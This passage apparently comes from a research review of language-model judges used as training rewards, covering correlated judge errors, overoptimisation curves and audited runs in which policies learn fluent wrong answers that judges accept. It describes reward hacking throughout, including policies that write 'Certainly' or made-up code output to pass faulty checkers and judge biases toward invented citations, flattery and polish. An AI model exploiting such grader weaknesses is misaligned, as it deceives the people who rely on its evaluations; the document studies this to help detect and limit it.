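Zhou tested a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges on wrong answers from a trained policy. Individually, the judges accepted 90.6%, 56.8% and 91.8% of these answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer about 47% of the time. The panel accepted 55%, only slightly less than the Llama judge alone.

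*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar problem on a labelling task without training. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones under a standard formula, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation). All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. This supports the claim that judges' errors overlap, but it doesn't show that plausibility is the cause, since ambiguous items or mistakes in the official labels would have the same effect.

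Panels can still help despite the inequality. In the example, each judge alone accepts 90% of polished wrong answers, while the panel accepts 73%, though a unanimous panel will also reject more correct answers. Zhou's stronger conclusion holds only where every judge's probability of accepting the same wrong answers approaches 1. A judge that runs the code or solves the problem independently may not follow the shared signal, and a unanimous panel can never accept more answers than its strictest member.

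### A proxy that helps before it hurts

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human opinion. They trained other reward models, mostly much smaller, to predict its choices. They then optimised policies against these proxies and scored the results with the original model. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the original model's score rose at first and then fell.

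They described the true score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. For reinforcement learning, the curve was:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets the later loss. The policy peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and by about 2.7 times that distance it has lost everything it gained. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their policies peaked later and higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's preferences stand in for true quality.

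Gao and colleagues think the true score falls mainly because the policy starts producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Longer answers may be better within the proxy's training data, for instance, but not at the lengths an optimised policy reaches. Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall, because if the proxy score were the true score plus unrelated, well-behaved noise, answers with higher proxy scores would still be better on average, only by less than the scores suggest.

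In that account, a developer who stops training near the peak keeps most of the benefit. Zhou's judge already accepted most wrong answers before training began, so stopping early couldn't have avoided the gap. Zhou's policy also stayed about as accurate as before, whereas *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for cases where the true reward falls as the proxy rises. Rewarding correct answers directly in the same set-up raised accuracy by only about three points, so the judge wasn't solely responsible for the lack of progress.

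### When optimising approval improves the task

Zhou's judge did accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. According to Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, that is enough for training to succeed if the judge's errors are random, meaning that all correct answers have the same chance of acceptance and so do all wrong ones. Under GRPO, correct answers then have an average advantage over wrong ones of (TPR − FPR) ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With a learning rate η, accuracy then changes at the rate:

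η × (TPR − FPR) ÷ σ × a² × (1 − a)²

Accuracy rises towards 100% if the judge approves correct answers at a higher rate (TPR) than incorrect ones (FPR), and falls towards zero if the reverse is true. Random errors affect how fast accuracy changes, but not whether it rises or falls. Rad and colleagues found the predicted switch when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a model that reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

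A judge's errors are often not random, and the two rates can then change as the policy does. Take a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers, 30% of plain wrong answers and 95% of polished wrong ones (invented figures). The policy starts with 20% correct answers, 40% plain errors and 40% polished errors. Applying the multiplicative update from the previous section to these acceptance rates, with a step size of 1, gives:

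| Updates | Accuracy | FPR | TPR − FPR | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.625 | 0.275 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.811 | 0.089 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.905 | −0.005 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.950 | −0.050 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.950 | −0.050 | 0.95 |

At first, correct answers and polished errors both displace plain errors. Once the plain errors are nearly gone, the polished ones displace the correct answers. Accuracy rises and then falls, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, although the judge never changed and its flaw was there from the start. Rad and colleagues' rule gives the right direction at every step, but the starting rates don't predict the outcome. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may drift during training.

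*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested this kind of error by planting faults in an otherwise exact checker for sums of decimals. One version accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The policy learned to write "Certainly" and then show working that was mostly sound, and its accuracy levelled off below what it reached with a checker without the fault. When the accepted word was "python", the policy learned to write code followed by a made-up output, and its accuracy collapsed to near zero.

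The outcome depended on how common the trigger was at the start and on whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than the others. The false-positive rate before training predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it initially accepted fewer wrong answers. These faults were deliberately built into a simple program, and a language model's errors are likely to be messier. Gupta and Joshi note that the theory of random errors under GRPO does not yet have an equivalent for exploitable errors.

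For optimisation to keep improving accuracy, then, TPR has to stay above FPR as the policy changes. A judge is safest when it accepts correct answers more often than any kind of wrong answer the policy can readily write. As a rough guide, in one comparison Gupta and Joshi report, judges with at most 81% accuracy left a policy worse than it started, while those with at least 92% improved it. Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers can still miss an error that only becomes common during training.

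A high starting accuracy also helps, since 1 − a limits how much approval the policy can gain from its errors. The policy in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, which learned almost as much from a judge as from an answer key, started at 72.2% accuracy. But a high average can include problems the policy never solves, which matters because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. A policy with 90% accuracy might always solve nine problems out of ten and never solve the tenth. On the tenth, a is zero, so training has no correct answers to reinforce and can only shift the policy toward the wrong answers the judge rates highest.

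## What tests of fixed judges show about their errors

Researchers can find many of a judge's errors without training a policy. They keep the judge fixed, change one feature of an answer that shouldn't affect its quality, and see whether the verdict changes.

### How the tests work

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran such tests on 972 pairs of answers, each with one answer labelled as better. Some alterations swapped the order of the answers, and others added an invented citation to one of them. The researchers sent 13,251 altered prompts to seven language models and eight typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. Because verdicts can also change by chance, they sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the rate of changes between the two runs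 from the rate after an alteration. A judge that changes 15 verdicts in 100 after an alteration and 5 in 100 on a plain repeat has an excess of 10 in 100.

A judge's measured accuracy can depend on which answer gets the added feature. The typed decision models tended to mark down answers with invented citations. Adding the citation to the worse answer raised the median model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding it to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%. If a test had added citations only to worse answers, this tendency would have looked like good judgement.

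A judge can also pick the wrong answer because it doesn't understand the question, which is an error but not a bias. To separate such errors from bias, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, count only the pairs that a judge first got right. They then remove a feature from the better answer, add it to the worse one, and have a stronger model check that the better answer is still better. To test for position bias, they only swap the order of the answers. The table gives the percentage of initially correct verdicts that became wrong.

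| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Agreement with the user | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 52.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 26.9 | 45.8 |
| Prometheus-7B (fine-tuned to judge) | 51.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 45.4 | 30.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 13.7 | – |

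These percentages probably overstate the bias of the better judges, because they include changes that would have happened by chance. Across all twelve features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right. GPT-3.5 Turbo's counts were 1,087 and 118, an imbalance that is much harder to explain by chance.

Accuracy on unaltered answers doesn't measure these weaknesses. Two reward models in the study both picked the better answer about 83% of the time when the answers were unaltered, but the alterations overturned 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

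### Length and formatting

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that judges favoured long answers more than people do, but this has changed. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in the answers' lengths was at most about 0.01. Lukassen and colleagues found that the five 2026 language models they tested even marked down a better answer when it contained redundant sentences, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding.

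A correlation near zero doesn't prove that length has no effect, since a judge could reward useful detail and punish padding by similar amounts. Smaller judges may still favor longer answers. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on pairs designed to test for length bias, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 94% of the time and Gemma 4 26B only 76%.

Formatting was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's largest weakness among the twelve features. Newer judges did much better in a test by Yin and colleagues, which paired wrong mathematics solutions that had neat headings and typeset equations with correct solutions in plain text. Opus 4.6 chose the correct solution 97.6% of the time and Gemma 91.2%. These judges are newer, but the task is also easier in one respect, because a judge can check arithmetic. The pairs behind the table came from general requests, where the better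 answer may be only slightly better.

### Position

Older studies found that judges changed between 25% and 50% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the two judges from 2024 changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. None of the five judges from 2026 exceeded chance by more than 6 verdicts per 100.

Position bias has not disappeared. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the rate of choosing the first answer was 0.4 percentage points away from one half for Opus 4.6 and 19.2 points away for Qwen3-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points away on their chat questions. On news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), however, its verdicts conflicted after a swap on 908 pairs, and it chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared answers that contained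 advertising, and swapping the order produced an average error rate of 31.4%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of the pairs in one set of long texts.

Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures. A judge that favours the first answer in half of its unreliable verdicts and the second in the other half would look unbiased by Norman and colleagues' measure but still fail a swap test.

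Close calls probably explain much of the rest. In most of the tests on typed decision models, alterations reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model gave with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. Comparing two answers from the same policy is likely to produce many close calls, so a judge with little position bias on a benchmark may have more in training.

Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order won't reveal a judge's position bias. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated their verdicts, even though both had a strong position bias.

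A feature can also affect the reward without changing the verdict. Position, citations, emotional tone and claims about majority opinion each moved the median typed decision model's probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of prompts where its verdict stayed the same. Some developers use the judge's probability as the reward, as Wang did on the grade-school problems, and GRPO would then reinforce any feature that raises it. These shifts are harmless if only the verdict counts.

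### Tone, citations and agreement

To test whether a confident tone misleads judges, Yin and colleagues opened wrong answers with phrases such as "It is definitively established that" and made the correct answers sound unsure. Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b and Gemma did so about 92% to 93% of the time. All three did worse when the wrong answers included invented studies and academic jargon. Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 79% of those pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 71%, and Gemma in 51%, which is no better than guessing. The citations may not have caused every error, because these accuracies also reflect ordinary mistakes and the questions were about common misconceptions.

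Invented citations helped an answer in Yin and colleagues' tests but hurt it in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that Yin and colleagues wrote the false authority into the answer itself, while Lukassen and colleagues added a reference in brackets at the end, sometimes an implausible one. If so, the effect depends on how well the citation is done, and a policy could learn to do it better during training.

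Emotional tone had the largest effect on the typed decision models. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, sad, fearful or cheerful tone cut the median model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Both answers in each pair reached the correct result and differed only in clarity, so the judges weren't accepting wrong answers. An angry explanation may also really be less clear. But *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that people saw no measurable change in quality after similar rewrites for tone, length and citations.

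The test for agreement adds flattery or agreement to the worse answer. For example, when a user claims that 0.11 is larger than 0.9, the worse answer replies that this is absolutely right. This addition overturned 8.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 26.9% of Qwen3-8B's. The seven reward models lost between 10.5% and 20.5% of theirs.

Judges may also follow an opinion attributed to people other than the user. Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt claiming that most people preferred the worse answer. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, while two typed decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. Converting the language model into a dedicated judge apparently made it more likely to follow the claimed opinion, but the tests don't show which step of the conversion was responsible.

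Some judges even accept answers with no content, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*

### Self-preference

Chen and colleagues mainly studied self-preference, a judge's tendency to choose its own answers over another model's. Earlier studies mostly used conversations and summaries, where it is hard to tell whether the judge was wrong to prefer its own work. Chen and colleagues used mathematical, factual and programming problems with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, seeing each pair in both orders.

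Much of the self-preference was justified. On MATH500 problems where one answer was right and the other wrong, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

Both results can hold because a strong model is seldom wrong when it disagrees with a rival. Suppose a judge and a rival disagree on 100 problems, and the judge is right on 96 of them. If it chooses its own answer on 95 of those 96 and on 3 of the other 4, 97% of its self-preference is justified, but it has endorsed three-quarters of its own errors. On mathematics and factual questions, the more accurate models were more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong.

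The 86% doesn't show that the model favoured the answer because it had written it. A model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. In January 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this, the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They take a problem on which the judge's answer is worse than a rival's and replace the judge's answer with one from a third model that is also worse than the rival's. Self-preference is then the difference:

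self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks the third model's inferior answer)

Applying the control to 37,448 comparisons from reproductions of four earlier studies left only 51% of the initial findings statistically significant, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. On MATH500, Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.6%, which was 5.1 percentage points less than it gave to other models' wrong answers. GPT-4 also favoured other models' inferior news summaries over its own.

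Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers by 20.0 points on MATH500 and 19.3 on MMLU, but these figures cover only 20 and 50 problems because it made so few errors. The control is also imperfect, since two answers can both lose to a rival without being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues also tried substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar but noisier.

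The correction changes the explanation for these errors more than it changes the risk for training. If a judge prefers a wrong answer, the policy gets the reward whether the judge favored its own writing or failed to understand the problem. The remedy would depend on the cause, though. Replacing the judge with another model removes self-preference, but doesn't help much if the new judge fails on the same problems. When the policy judges two of its own answers, a general preference for its own writing can't decide the winner, but the policy can still choose the wrong answer because it can't tell which one is right.

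Chen and colleagues found that judges endorsed fewer of their own errors when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning did not help consistently, and some Qwen models showed more self-preference when they reasoned.

### How fine-tuned judges age

Developers often fine-tune a small model on examples of good verdicts because it costs less to run than a large general one. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee resistance to bias, as Prometheus-7B shows. A fine-tuned judge also learns from the answers of particular models, and those models go out of date.

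Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether judges trained on answers from weaker models remain accurate on answers from stronger ones. The older, weaker group of models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the newer, stronger group solved 42% to 50%. The researchers fine-tuned three models with each of three training methods, producing nine judges trained on the weaker group's answers. They tested the judges on pairs containing a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. All nine were less accurate on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

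Stronger models' mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot, so that drop alone doesn't prove that the judges had become outdated. A better comparison has different judges grade the same answers. On the stronger group's answers, judges trained on that group beat judges trained on the weaker group in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Judges trained on the stronger group could also grade the weaker group's answers, scoring between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on those answers.

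Continuing to train an old judge on new answers recovered much of the loss, and for two of the three models it worked about as well as retraining from scratch. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judge was also less accurate on questions absent from its training, by as much as 10.2 points.

Singh and colleagues compared different generations of models, so their experiments don't show how quickly a judge would become outdated within a single training run.

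### Which errors will training find?

Tests of a fixed judge show which errors exist, but not which ones a policy will learn to exploit, because the experimenter chooses the feature and adds it to answers that another model wrote. A strong bias towards citations may never matter if the policy doesn't cite anything, whereas a slight bias towards polish was enough to ruin the policy in the three-answer example. Training runs are needed to test whether anyone can predict which flaw a policy will exploit.

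In Lukassen and colleagues' tests of emotional tone, some rewrites changed the verdict of almost every language-model judge, while others changed almost none. The particular prompt and wording accounted for about 90% of the variation. A judge with a low average error may therefore still have a few prompts on which a certain wording nearly always wins, and a policy that writes many answers to each prompt has many chances to produce that wording.

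## Training runs audited with a hidden answer key

The clearest evidence of what a policy learns from its judge comes from mathematics, where researchers can use a hidden answer key to count how many of the answers the judge accepted are correct.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B was both the policy and the judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote and graded four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training problems. Each DPO pair consisted of an accepted answer and a rejected answer to the same problem. Zhou repeated the experiment with three random seeds and audited the results on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

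Acceptance rose from 71.6% to 93.8% on average while accuracy stayed near 20%, and results varied by only a point or two between seeds. Zhou also ran five rounds instead of two, checking 128 problems after each. Acceptance stayed around 90%, and accuracy still showed no clear change.

The model probably learned little about arithmetic from most of the training pairs. Its error rates on the test problems suggest that most of the answers it accepted at the start were wrong, as were about 97% of those it rejected. A typical pair would therefore contain two wrong answers, and DPO would train the model to favour whatever had led it to accept one of them.

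Because the model graded itself, training changed the judge as well as the answers, so a more lenient judge could also have caused the rise. Zhou ruled this out by having the untrained model grade the wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the old ones and 89% of the new ones. In the same check, acceptance rose from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The wrong answers had become more convincing, even though those that passed after training were shorter on average than those that had passed before. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

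DPO alone didn't cause the inflation either. When Zhou picked the preferred answers with the answer key instead of the judge, the judge–truth gap moved by less than 0.01. In the same comparison, training on the judge's verdicts raised acceptance by 14 points. So the verdicts caused the rise in acceptance, but they may not explain the flat accuracy, since training with the answer key raised accuracy by only about 3 points.

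### Whether other judges accept the same errors

If the policy had learned only the quirks of Qwen3-4B, a different judge would still catch its errors. To test this, Zhou had four other models grade the answers from before and after training. The table below also includes the unanimous panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma. Its rates for correct answers come from adding Zhou's figures.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Correct answers accepted, before → after |
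|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Panel of three | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after the training, although the policy had trained against only one of them. Using a larger Qwen judge helped a little, but even the largest accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers. By the end, the panel barely separated right answers from wrong ones. About 22% of the answers that passed all three judges were right, compared with 20% of all answers. These figures come from the mildest of the three seeds. Averaged over all three, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers.

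On 117 test problems, none of the three judges had accepted the policy's original answer, but all three accepted its new, wrong one. This supports Zhou's argument that reference-free judges share their mistakes, but the Llama judge's results fit that argument only partly. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points, the smallest rise of the five, and its rejection rate for correct answers rose by 10 points. More plausible wrong answers wouldn't explain why it rejected more correct ones.

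### A second model family, and ordinary reasoning

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five seeds and 256 test problems. The judge's acceptance rate started at about 65%. In three seeds it rose to between 81% and 86% while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two it ended at 60% and 64%, and the judge accepted no more wrong answers than before.

The inflated Gemma runs also developed differently from the Qwen ones. Their answers got longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. In two of these runs, a Qwen judge's acceptance of wrong answers also rose, from 35% to 62% and 64%, so the effect wasn't specific to Gemma as the judge. The five runs used the same model and method, so whether a policy learns to exploit its judge seems to depend partly on chance, and a single clean run is not much reassurance.

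The gap was so large partly because the answer format suppressed reasoning and kept accuracy low. When Zhou let the models reason normally, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the judge–truth gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model was 89% truthful and the gap was slightly negative. Model size mattered much less than accuracy. With reasoning suppressed, the gap ended between 0.53 and 0.64 for all four Qwen3 models, which ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

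The gap was small because few answers were wrong, so it isn't evidence that the judge had become more careful. In the one run with normal reasoning for which Zhou reports the rate, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. On harder problems, where more answers would be wrong, the same judge could still approve many errors.

Harder tasks can produce low accuracy even when the model reasons freely. Under those conditions, Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs that passed hidden tests only 27% of the time. Letting the model pick its favourite of 16 attempts widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.59 but raised the pass rate to just 29%. This supports using suppressed reasoning as a stand-in for difficulty, though Zhou only had the model select among finished programs and didn't train a policy on them.

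### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang's runs fill part of that gap, because the policies wrote out their working and the judges were separate models with fixed weights. Wang paired Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, making twelve pairings with two to four seeds each. Each run lasted 150 to 250 steps of GRPO. Before this training, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger solved 61%.

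To compare judges that started out with different weaknesses, Wang measures how much of the possible damage has occurred:

fooled fraction = (FPR − starting FPR) ÷ (1 − starting FPR)

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 22% of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers at first and 54% later, which gives (0.54 − 0.22) ÷ (1 − 0.22) = 0.41. A value of 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table lists the average over steps 101 to 150, by which time most curves had flattened. It is sorted by the judge's AUC before training, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 for guessing).

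| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 0.85 |
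| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 61% → 47% | not recorded | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 0.97 |

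Averaged over seeds, no pairing gained more than 4 points of accuracy at any check during training. With 200 test problems, chance alone moves these figures by 3 or 4 points, so a small real gain could have gone unnoticed. With the weakest judges, the policies lost much of the skill they began with, and these losses are too large to be chance. This didn't happen in Zhou's runs. One of these policies went from solving a third of the problems to almost none, while its judge came to approve every answer.

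The lack of progress can be confidently attributed to the judges only for the larger policy, which gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6) when correctness was the reward. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with that reward.

A developer watching accuracy during training could easily have missed all this. GRPO trains on answers that the policy samples partly at random, and the accuracy of those answers rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings. For the small policy with the 7-billion Qwen judge, it rose from 23% to 47%. Wang then tested several policies at step 50, both with random sampling and with the most probable word chosen every time. Under the 3-billion Qwen judge, the larger policy's sampled answers had improved by 23 points, but its most probable answers had improved by only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving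 the answers that were already most probable. The same thing happened early in training when the reward was correctness, so it is an effect of this kind of training and not a sign of judge hacking. Accuracy on sampled answers can therefore rise even when a policy has learned almost no new mathematics.

Wang and an AI agent read 220 answers that had fooled a judge. In 127 of them, the first mistake was a wrong plan, such as a missing step. Another 54 began with an arithmetic slip and 28 with a misread quantity. Most were fluent, confident solutions, and in nearly every pairing they were shorter than the wrong answers that the judge rejected. A few were actually correct. In a separate check of 300 answers that judges had accepted but the marking program had marked wrong, 17 were correct and the program had misread them. Of those 17, 12 came from the larger policy paired with the 7-billion-parameter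 Qwen judge. Correcting for this lowers that pairing's fooled fraction from 0.41 to 0.37.

Wang's errors carried over to another judge less reliably than Zhou's did. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge barely fooled a Llama judge, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges carried over somewhat more, at 0.07 to 0.36. On the same scale, Zhou's figures are 0.17 for Llama and 0.65 for Gemma. Judges share blind spots, but the overlap seems to vary a lot between pairs of models, and Zhou's strongest cross-family result depends on Gemma.

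### Whether the judge's skill or its lead over the policy matters

Judges with a higher AUC tended to end up less fooled. Across the twelve pairings, the Spearman rank correlation between AUC and how much the judge was fooled was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14 (−1 would mean that the better judge was always fooled less). Within each family, the larger judge was also fooled less. Size was a poor predictor across families, as judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 with the same policy.

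This could mean that a skilled judge is hard to exploit whatever policy it faces, or that a judge's resistance to exploitation depends on how much more skilled it is than the policy. Kenton and colleagues suggest the second when they write that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. In the first case, developers may be able to keep using a good judge as policies improve, but in the second, they need a better judge for every better policy. Kenton and colleagues did find that weakening their judge sped up the hacking, but weakening a judge reduces both its skill and its lead over the policy, so the result fits both explanations.

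Wang looked for pairings in which the less skilled judge has the larger lead over the policy. Wang measured the lead as logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The lead is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40 for the 3-billion Qwen judge and the small policy, and 1.49 for the 7-billion Qwen judge and the larger policy. The 3-billion judge's fooled fraction still reached one half after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion judge, and ended at 0.82 instead of 0.41. If the lead determined how quickly a judge is fooled, the 3-billion judge should have taken at least as long. A second comparison, which Wang had also chosen before running the 3-billion judge, gave a similar result, with 19 steps compared with 37.

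That counts against the lead, at least when the judge is the stronger model, but it doesn't settle the question, mainly because there were only two policies. The lead is the judge's AUC on another scale minus a constant for the policy, so the two measures rank judges identically for any one policy and can disagree only when comparing pairings with different policies. The lead's correlation with the final fooled fraction was −0.30, weaker than the −0.69 for AUC, but the interval for the difference reaches zero. Neither measure had a clear correlation with speed. The intervals are also too narrow, because the calculation treats the twelve pairings as independent although they share judges and policies.

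A more direct test of the lead account keeps the judge fixed and changes the policy, and Wang's results on this test conflict. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 in 90 steps and the smaller one took about 190, as the lead account predicts. Against the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy was faster, taking 26 steps while the larger took 37. The difference for the 7-billion-parameter judge also nearly disappears if the threshold is 0.3 instead of 0.5.

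These runs also don't properly test Kenton and colleagues' case, in which the judge is worse at the task than the policy. Wang's only judge smaller than its policy, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 58.5% of the problems, about as many as the policy. It ended almost completely fooled, but so did the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the same policy, so comparing them can't show whether a judge with a smaller lead over the policy is fooled more. Settling the question would require testing the same set of judges with several policies, ranging from weaker than the judges to stronger.

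Some of Wang's analysis is also exploratory, because the definition of the lead and the correlations over twelve pairings came after the results. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang reports checking the results.

Relative size can't be the whole explanation. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, the same ratio as between Wang's 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the small policy. Yet the policy in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* learned about as much from its judge as from an answer key, and the difference between reward and truth stayed stable over the 100 steps. However, that policy was a stronger model than Wang's small one, the run was short, and the company that wrote the paper also built the judge.

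### Which flaw a policy finds first

Wang's and Zhou's measurements pooled all wrong answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. Their judges' task was easier than that of reference-free judges because they were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. The six judges they measured were 93% to 99% accurate on ordinary answers, but some accepted answers with no mathematics in them, such as stray symbols or a bare claim to be correct. The study covers 14 such patterns, all known from earlier work.

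A policy can't learn from a flaw that it never stumbles on, and it won't keep using a pattern that the judge rejects. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply two rates, both measured before training:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

The runs used 256 answers per step. If the policy produces one pattern in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, that pattern is rewarded about 3.1 times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). A second pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time would be rewarded about 1.2 times. The second pattern is more likely to fool the judge when it appears, but training would reinforce the first more than twice as often.

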